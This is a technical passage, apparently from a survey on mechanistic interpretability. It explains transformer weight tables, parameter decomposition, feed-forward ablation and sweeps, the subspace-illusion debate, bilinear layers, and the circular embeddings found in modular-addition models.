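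Elhage and colleagues checked V-composition separately. They froze the attention patterns and ran the model several times, limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Paths through two heads did little to reduce the model's errors.

### Which quantities have meaning

The method works with products because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $R$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q R$ and $W_K$ with $W_K R^{-\top}$ (the inverse of $R$, transposed). The product stays the same:

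$$W_Q R\,(W_K R^{-\top})^\top = W_Q R R^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The scores stay the same, although every query and key may change. $R$ doesn't have to be a rotation, so even the length of a query, or the angle between two queries, has no meaning of its own. Likewise, we can replace $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1} W_O$ without changing the head's output. This is a good reason to measure the length of what a token passes on after $W_O$, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, rather than before it.

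The entries of the QK table are partly arbitrary too. Adding a constant $c_i$ to every score in a row has no effect on the attention pattern, since the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+c_i)}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}+c_i)} = \frac{\exp(c_i)\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(c_i)\sum_m \exp(s_{im})} = a_{ij}$$

In the example, the row (2, −1, −1) gives the same attention as (3, 0, 0). The −1 means only that B scores 3 less than A, and its negative sign means nothing on its own. Subtracting each row's average before plotting the table helps, but entries in different rows still aren't directly comparable, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise them.

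Adding a positive constant to a column, by contrast, changes the attention pattern by making all the other tokens attend more to one token. Multiplying a row by 2 also changes the pattern, by concentrating attention on the highest scores. As with the QK table, adding a constant to a row of the OV table has no effect on the result, because the model's predicted probabilities come from a final softmax over the logits.

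### Where the tables fall short

The QK table above leaves out position. If the model adds a position vector $p_i$ to each embedding, the score contains $(e_{x_i}+p_i)\,W_Q W_K^\top (e_{x_j}+p_j)^\top$, which expands into four tables: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For a head that attends mainly to the previous token, the token-with-token table may contain nothing of interest. Rotary encodings (RoPE) insert a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ that depends on the distance between the two positions, so each distance has its own QK table.

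Layer normalisation causes a different problem. Before a layer reads a vector, most transformers subtract the average of its entries and divide by their spread. We can absorb the subtraction into the neighbouring weights because it is linear. The division depends on the whole vector, so a table entry gives the right contribution only up to a factor that varies from input to input. In the first layer, we can normalise every embedding in advance if position vectors don't enter the residual stream. We can't do this in later layers, which makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

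Zeros in a table can mislead as well. A head may have a zero for a pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair. And with billions of entries per head, researchers tend to look at the largest ones, which may be unrepresentative. Small vocabularies avoid the size problem. For a transformer that outputs the largest of $K$ numbers, the tables are small enough to use in proofs about the model's accuracy.

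The feed-forward layer is the biggest obstacle. We can make a table of how strongly each token drives each hidden neuron, either directly ($W_E W_1$) or through the attention head ($W_E W_V W_O W_1$), and another of how each neuron affects the logits ($W_2 W_U$). But the ReLU between them keeps a neuron at zero until its total input passes a threshold, so one token's effect depends on which other tokens contribute to that input, and no table of token pairs can record that.

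### A task small enough for complete tables

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, chose a task with very small token tables. Indirect object identification means completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the symbolic version, an input is BOS, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker called MID, and the model has to output the name that occurs only once. Six names give 60 possible inputs and, with the two special tokens, a vocabulary of 8. The models have a width of 8 and no feed-forward layer or layer normalisation.

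With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. This was because MID's row in the QK table was almost flat, and in the OV table each name raised its own logit and slightly lowered the other's. The head therefore picked out both names without distinguishing between them. The current token is always MID, so the query is the same in every sequence and can't select whichever name occurs twice.

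With two heads, the model reached 100%. Adhikari compared each head's output with the embeddings of the correct and incorrect names. The first head's output was closest to the sum of the two embeddings, and the second's was closest to the correct name's embedding minus the incorrect one's. These matches were only approximate, so adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name's embedding and doubles the correct one's.

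Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the repeated name in third place and, of the first two names, to the one that isn't repeated. The QK table limits how far this can be true, because changing the third name doesn't change the scores of the first two or the ratio between their weights. So for a given pair of names in the first two places, the head can't shift its attention from one to the other depending on which is repeated. Patterns averaged over many names can still show such a shift if some names have higher scores than others.

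The eigenvalue summary was 1 for the first head's OV matrix, as expected for copying, and 0.55 for the second's. Half of the second matrix's eigenvalues were positive and the other half were complex with negative real parts, which fits a head that both copies and subtracts. The 0.55 alone would suggest a head that mostly copies.

Position mattered, since a two-head model trained without positional information got only about 70% right. A model with two layers of one head each also solved the task, but it depended least on the route that induction heads use, from the first layer's output to the second layer's keys. Removing that output from the keys cut accuracy by only 27%, compared with 93% for the values and about 100% for the queries.

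### Splitting the weights into simpler parts

The tables divide a model by attention head, with one QK table and one OV table for each. But a single head may do several unrelated things, and several heads may share a task. Parameter decomposition instead derives the division from the trained weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components. They aim to need as few components as possible on any one input and to make each component as simple as possible, meaning low rank, so that it reads from and writes to few directions.

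To find them, Braun and colleagues estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input and run the network with only the most important components. They then adjust the components until this reduced network gives the same output as the original.

The first test of the method used a network that compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers and reconstructs them, with only a few inputs active at a time. Each column of its weight matrix $W$ corresponds to one input, so the correct decomposition has five components, one per column. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, could find at most two. The new method found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, though they were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short.

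A harder test used a network in which 50 neurons compute 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more reliable and reduced the compute it needs. They split each matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small extra network predicts how important each part is on a given input. Training shrinks the less important parts by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. On the compression networks, the cosine similarity was 1.000 and the lengths were within about 3% of the true ones.

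The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions. The earlier method split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, but the newer one found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen setting made the earlier answer wrong. They were not sure beforehand which answer to expect, so this network is a weaker test than the compression networks. Results on the networks with several layers also varied with the random starting point.

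Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, later applied the method to attention, using a transformer with two layers of one head each, trained on a task that requires an induction head. A special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. The method found one part in each query and key matrix, one in the first layer's value matrix and 11 in the second's. This fits the expected circuit, since finding a position takes only one direction, while the second layer's values have to identify one of 128 tokens.

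The parts reproduced the model's output almost exactly, but not its first-layer attention pattern. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the right answer is hard to establish even for a toy transformer, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

Decomposition can also avoid the enormous tables in a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. In the second attention layer, the query matrix had 15 parts in use and the key matrix had 48, leaving 720 pairs to examine instead of 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. One query part was active on forms of "to be", and one key part was active on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before them. Most parts had weights in all six heads. The pair that seemed to handle attention to recent tokens did so in several heads, which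 a table for a single head would not show.

The decomposition is still a rough copy of the original model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts marked as important on each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant parts. The output held up fairly well against 20 steps of this search but broke down completely by 160. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to models as large as Qwen-3-8b (about 8 billion parameters), but no model of that size has a known answer to check the results against.

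## Ablating and sweeping the feed-forward layer (from 2021)

Tables of token pairs can't describe the feed-forward layer, so researchers examine its neurons one at a time, feed it made-up inputs, or replace parts of it and measure how much worse the model performs.

### A neuron as a pattern and an output

The formula for the layer splits into one term per hidden neuron. If $w_k$ is the $k$-th column of $W_1$, $b_k$ is the neuron's bias and $r_k$ is the $k$-th row of $W_2$, then

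$$f(h') = \sum_{k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h'\cdot w_k + b_k)\, r_k + b_2$$

Each neuron compares the mixed token with $w_k$. If the match exceeds the threshold $-b_k$, the neuron adds a multiple of $r_k$ to the output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls $w_k$ the key and $r_k$ the value, and proposes that keys match patterns in the text and values push the prediction towards whatever usually follows those patterns.

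They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer at random and, for each one, found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. One neuron in the first layer responded most to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded most to text ending in a range of times.

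The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into scores over the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10 and matched at most 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so there is a connection, but for most neurons the value doesn't predict the next word in that example.

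A list of neuron descriptions also doesn't describe the layer as a whole. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. Still, single neurons are not obviously a worse starting point than the newer features produced by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into more readable parts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the two and finds only a small difference in interpretability.

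### Reading the weights of a small layer

In a small model there is no need to search for examples, since the table $W_E W_1$ lists how strongly every token drives every neuron. Take a layer with one neuron that reads two quantities, the amount $u$ of $e_A$ in the mixed token and the amount $v$ of $e_B$:

$$f(u, v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$$

Both input weights are 1, the bias is −1 and the output weight is 1. If $u$ and $v$ can only be 0 or 1, the neuron is active only when both are 1, so we can tell from the weights, without any experiment, that it computes "A and B".

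With more neurons, it helps to know which changes to the weights leave the layer's output the same. Rotating the hidden layer would change the function because ReLU acts on each hidden number separately, so individual neurons are more meaningful than individual entries of the residual stream. But a neuron's scale is arbitrary. Doubling its input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change the layer's output, so a large input weight means little without the output weights.

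The singular values of $W_1$ show how many directions of the mixed token affect the layer. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of parts. Each part takes the mixed token's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and passes the result to the neurons. A direction with a singular value of zero has no effect on any neuron. In the example, $W_1$ is a single column (1, 1), and its only singular value is $\sqrt{2}$, for the direction in which $u$ and $v$ rise equally. If $u$ rises and $v$ falls by the same amount, the neuron's input doesn't change.

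Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of counting models with a 32-letter alphabet and at least 99% accuracy. In architectures that can solve the task only by storing the alphabet in the feed-forward layer, the 32 largest singular values stood above the rest, which fits one direction per letter. In architectures that can also count by comparing tokens during attention, the largest singular value was often far above the others, which fits a layer that reads the count from a single shared direction. But these models also showed a small dip after the first 32 values, and Behrens and colleagues leave open whether they use one method or a mixture. The singular values also need cautious reading because the scale of each neuron is arbitrary, and rescaling a neuron changes the non-zero values, though not the number of zeros.

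The decomposition also leaves out the bias. *Beyond Components* (2025) includes it by appending a constant 1 to the input and the bias to the matrix, which turns the column in the example into (1, 1, −1). The ReLU still comes afterwards, so the decomposition describes the neurons' pre-activations but not their outputs.

### Sweeping the layer

A sweep treats the layer as a function to plot. For a model with softmax attention, the steps are as follows.

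1. Cut the trained feed-forward layer out of the model and keep the learned embeddings.
2. Build an input that resembles a mixed token, such as $e_r + \alpha e_s + (1-\alpha)e_t$. The first term is the position's own embedding, and the other two have weights that add up to 1, as attention weights do.
3. Raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps and plot the predicted class. It is worth plotting the logits too, because the class stays the same until one logit overtakes another.
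4. Run the whole model on real sequences, and mark on the plot the values that $\alpha$ takes there.
5. Repeat with other tokens in place of $r$, $s$ and $t$. If the curves coincide, the prediction depends on $\alpha$ and not on which tokens are present.

Behrens and colleagues used inputs of this kind, and the curves coincided in one of their counting models. One can also run symbolic regression on the plotted values to search automatically for a formula that fits them.

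The choice of values for the other inputs can decide the result. These are the outputs of $f$ when $u$ varies and $v$ stays fixed:

| $u$ | $v = 0$ | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

When $v$ is 0, the output stays at 0 until $u$ passes 1, so sweeping $u$ from 0 to 1 would suggest that $u$ has no effect, even though the output rises from the start when $v$ is 1. Any function that combines its inputs can make a sweep depend on the fixed input in this way, including the functions needed for modular addition. In two of the counting models, the coefficient that determines the answer is the one for the letter on the residual connection. Sweeping the amount of B with C on the residual connection would therefore reveal very little about how the layer counts Bs.

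A grid over both variables avoids the problem here, but the number of possible grids grows quickly. An alphabet of 32 letters has 4,960 sets of three, and a language model has far too many combinations to try, so a flat curve is evidence only about the settings someone tested.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement

A researcher can ablate a neuron, a direction or a whole layer by replacing its value, then measure how far the outputs move from the originals over many inputs. The result depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the component's average over the inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on an input built to match the original except in the feature under study.

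Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add a method that uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them.

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything, since the replacement doesn't depend on the input. Any difference in damage between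 them therefore comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation always does the least damage of the four, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and no constant does less damage than $a^*$.

In the running example, the output at $u = v = 1$ is 1. Setting $v$ to 0 changes it to 0, and setting $v$ to a mean of 0.5 changes it to 0.5. The table gives the mean squared error over all inputs when $u$ and $v$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and when they are always equal.

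| Replacement for $v$ | Error, $u$ and $v$ independent | Error, $u$ and $v$ always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.125 (with $a^* = 0.5$) | 0 (with $a^* = 1$) |

When the inputs are always equal, fixing $v$ at 1 makes the output equal to $u$, which is always correct, so the measured effect is 0. The effect measured by the three older methods comes entirely from spoofing. An effect of 0 is the right answer if the question is whether the model needs the information in $v$, since $u$ carries the same information. But the neuron does read $v$, and someone recovering the algorithm would want to know that.

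Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, using indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. Counterfactual ablation is only a rough standard, since its replacement still depends on the input, but zero ablation's low correlation is a good reason not to use it by default. The disadvantage of optimal ablation is that it needs a separate training run for each component, because $a^*$ has no formula.

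### Redundancy and compensation

When $u$ and $v$ are always equal, optimally ablating either one alone adds no error. Replacing both with constants makes the output constant, so the error can't fall below 0.25. Ablating neurons one at a time can miss two that duplicate each other for the same reason. Ablating them together would reveal them, but a layer with 32 neurons has 496 pairs and more than four billion possible groups.

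Ablation can also make a component that is important in the intact model look unimportant, because later parts of the model can compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer of a language model during factual recall increased the effect of another attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after ablating single heads in several models on ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

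This can happen without anything switching on in response to the ablation. Suppose a later layer always subtracts 0.6 times the output of the neuron $f$. At $u = v = 1$, the neuron adds 1 and the later layer adds −0.6, for a total of 0.4. Zeroing the neuron removes both contributions, so the total falls by only 0.4. The later layer appears to make up 0.6 of the loss even though it applies the same coefficient before and after.

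Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair works. They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement $x$ with a partner $x'$ that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They swept the activation $a$ of those neurons along a line:

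$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a(x)-a(x')}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the partner's value, and at 0 it is halfway between them. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set the neuron to a value on this line, but the corresponding $\lambda$ varies from statement to statement, so an ablation is a sweep that tests only one, uncontrolled value of $\lambda$ per statement.

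At each step, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a part that switches on only after damage would give a curve with a bend. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond the partner's value, the lines flattened out. Of the 81 slopes, 68 were reliably different from zero, and 52 of those belonged to parts that oppose the main neurons. That share applies only to the directions they chose, which all promote or suppress words about truth. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well.

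In the models with two main neurons, changing both by a small amount moved the later parts by more than the sum of the two separate changes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to redundancy, since the other neuron still carried the signal when only one was changed.

### Off-distribution inputs

If $v$ is always 0 or 1, its mean of 0.5 is an off-distribution input. To see how it can mislead, add two neurons to the example:

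$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.5)$$

On real inputs the new terms cancel, because both are 0 at $v = 0$ and they are 1 and −1 at $v = 1$. At $v = 0.5$ they add 0.5 to the output. Mean ablation at $u = v = 1$ now gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the original output, so $v$ would appear to have no effect. Sweeps can mislead in the same way wherever they go beyond the values marked in step 4.

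*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions push activations away from those that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the activations move only in directions that don't affect the later layers. The paper calls it pernicious if the change activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Penalising the divergence reduces the problem, but the paper shows this only in simple settings, and it has no general way to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there is nothing to check the method against.

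### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

The best-known example of a pernicious intervention comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It concerns interventions that replace an activation only along one direction. If $q$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ is the activation on the current input and $h^*$ is the activation on another, the new value is

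$$h + \big((h^* - h)\cdot q\big)\,q$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, so $x$ reaches the output only through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose $q$ points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, and we patch the component along $q$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. A researcher would conclude that $q$ carries $x$, although $h_3$ never changed. The patch changed the output by using the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$.

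Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent, to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched both the residual stream and the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. This layer has 3,072 hidden neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions (the nullspace of $W_2$) can't affect its output. As a test, they removed the part of the direction that lay in the nullspace and patched along the rest. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name.

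| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, even though patching the whole layer did not. Removing the nullspace part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal.

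Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks represent things across many neurons, and they see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid the nullspace. To show this, they apply the test to $h_3$ in the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a nullspace part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody agrees is genuine.

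That number depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The network has a single output, so the remainder always points the same way, and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this example. The more general point, that a genuine direction can lie largely in the nullspace, doesn't depend on the rescaling.

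Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because that experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and never tested it on others.

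The two groups agree on where GPT-2 Small stores information about name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% for the feed-forward layer and 70% for the residual stream, and they too concluded that the layer carries hardly any of this information. The groups disagree about what a successful patch along one direction proves. In this case, patching the whole layer takes little compute and would have signalled a possible problem.

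### Layers that can be analysed from their weights alone

Thresholds cause many of the difficulties above, and a different design avoids them. A bilinear layer has two input matrices, $W$ and $V$, and multiplies their results neuron by neuron instead of applying ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that any output of such a layer, with input $x$, can be written as

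$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each entry of $Q$ gives the joint effect of a pair of inputs, for every value they can take.

A bilinear layer can compute "A and B" as the product $uv$:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad uv = \frac{(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2}{4}$$

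Sweeping $u$ with $v = 0$ also gives a flat curve here, but the ½ in the corner of $Q$ shows the interaction between $u$ and $v$ without a sweep.

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce and colleagues also tried an interpretability challenge in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a hidden picture or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The bilinear method doesn't work on the original network, so they trained a new bilinear one on the same task. One of its eigenvalues stood out, and the corresponding eigenvector computed the similarity to the hidden picture.

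Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. In language modelling, Pearce and colleagues found that they did as well as standard layers for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers lag behind the best current designs in some settings, and proposes an activation function to close the gap while keeping the weights readable. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention by replacing softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, and reports that the resulting transformers are comparable to standard ones on natural language.

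All of these methods require training a new model. For existing transformers, the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which rewrites the whole network, including the feed-forward layers, as a single tensor. But the tensor depends on the input, so it describes only one run, as an attention pattern does.

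## Embedding overlaps and the modular addition models (from 2022)

Attention scores and hidden neurons are both computed from inner products, so what a small transformer can do with its tokens depends on the relative positions of their embeddings. Overlaps between embeddings, computed directly from the weights, show these positions. They are especially informative in networks trained on modular addition, which arrange the numbers in circles.

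### The overlap table

The overlap of two tokens $s$ and $t$ is the inner product $e_s\cdot e_t$. The overlaps of all pairs form a table with one row and one column per token:

$$W_E W_E^\top$$

If we first divide every embedding by its length, the entries in the table become cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1 and equal 1 on the diagonal. Rotating the residual stream changes neither the dot products nor the cosine similarities.

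Three shapes are common. For an alphabet of four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, they look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\-1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the diagonal table on the left, each token overlaps only with itself, so later layers can pick any token out of a mixture. In the table with blocks, tokens 0 and 1 have the same embedding, as do 2 and 3, so no later layer can tell the two tokens in a pair apart. Blocks in trained networks usually have high values rather than exact 1s, which suggests the network treats those tokens alike, though it may still be able to distinguish them.

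In the table on the right, each entry depends only on the difference between the two token numbers, which produces bands parallel to the diagonal. Four points spaced a quarter turn apart on a circle have exactly these overlaps. The bands wrap around, so token 0 overlaps with 3 as much as with 1. If the numbers lay along an open curve instead, its ends could be far apart, and the corners of the table wouldn't have to match the entries next to the diagonal.

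Shuffling the order of the tokens scatters blocks and bands in the table until they are hard to see, though a diagonal table stays diagonal. Special tokens can also have their own pattern. In one of their counting models, Behrens and colleagues found that the cosines between different letters clustered around one value and those between letters and BOS around another.

### Two baselines

Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 16 dimensions that is 0.25, so a single off-diagonal entry of that size could easily be chance. Among the 496 pairs formed by 32 such random embeddings, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.7.

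The other baseline is the best that training could achieve. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two different embeddings. It can be 0 if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. With $T$ tokens and fewer dimensions than that, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the least possible mutual coherence $\mu$:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{T-d}{d\,(T-1)}}$$

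The bound follows from the eigenvalues of the table of cosines. They add up to $T$, because the table has $T$ ones on its diagonal. At most $d$ of them are non-zero, because the embeddings span at most $d$ dimensions, so their squares add up to at least $T^2/d$. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the table's entries. Subtracting the $T$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $T^2/d - T$ for the other $T(T-1)$ entries, so their average square is at least $(T-d)/(d(T-1))$. The largest of these entries in absolute value is at least the square root of that average.

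For 32 tokens in 16 dimensions, the bound is $\sqrt{16/(16\times 31)}$, or about 0.18. A trained model with a mutual coherence of 0.2 therefore has embeddings spread almost as far apart as possible. Random embeddings would give about 0.7, so a value of 0.95 needs an explanation.

A set of embeddings reaches the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine. The three embeddings 120 degrees apart in the earlier example reach it, since their cosines are all −0.5 and the bound for three tokens in two dimensions is 0.5. For many combinations of token count and dimension, no such set exists, and finding one can be hard even when it does. Behrens and colleagues tried and failed to build sets of 32 embeddings that reach the bound in 29 and 30 dimensions. Their best set in 12 dimensions had a mutual coherence of 0.299, above the bound of 0.232.

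### Addition on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $P$. With $P = 7$, 3 + 5 gives 1. The results wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained on this task with $P = 113$. The input is the two numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The network has 128 numbers per embedding, four attention heads, 512 hidden neurons and no layer normalisation. The researchers used weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero during training. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

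The network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Some of the embeddings of the 113 numbers overlap, although 128 dimensions are enough to put them all at right angles to one another. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings, writing each column of $W_E$, with the numbers in order, as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, not counting the constant, only six had a non-negligible size in the embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

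A sine and a cosine of the same frequency place the numbers on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$\big(\cos \omega_k a,\; \sin \omega_k a\big), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

so adding 1 to $a$ moves it $k$ steps of 1/113 of a turn. If circle $k$ has radius $r_k$ and the circles lie at right angles to one another, the overlap of two numbers is

$$e_a \cdot e_b = \sum_k r_k^2 \cos\big(\omega_k (a-b)\big)$$

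The overlap between two numbers' embeddings depends only on the difference between the numbers, so the overlap table has bands. These need not be next to the diagonal. At frequency 14, adding 8 moves a number 112 of the 113 steps in a full turn, so numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on that circle. Six circles take up only 12 dimensions, and by the argument behind the Welch bound, 113 embeddings in 12 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.27. Random vectors in 128 dimensions have one of 0.09, so the structure would be noticeable in the table even before anyone saw the bands. If the sine and cosine directions differ in length or are not quite at right angles, the circles become ellipses and the bands are only approximate.

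Once the numbers are on a circle, adding them means adding their angles. The network can't do this directly, because it holds sines and cosines instead of angles, but two identities from school trigonometry make it possible:

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$

$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b$$

To score a possible answer $c$, the network then combines these with the sine and cosine of $\omega c$, which are fixed numbers that it can store in its output weights:

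$$\cos \omega(a+b-c) = \cos \omega(a+b)\cos \omega c + \sin \omega(a+b)\sin \omega c$$

The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of $P$. The model therefore computes the remainder without division.

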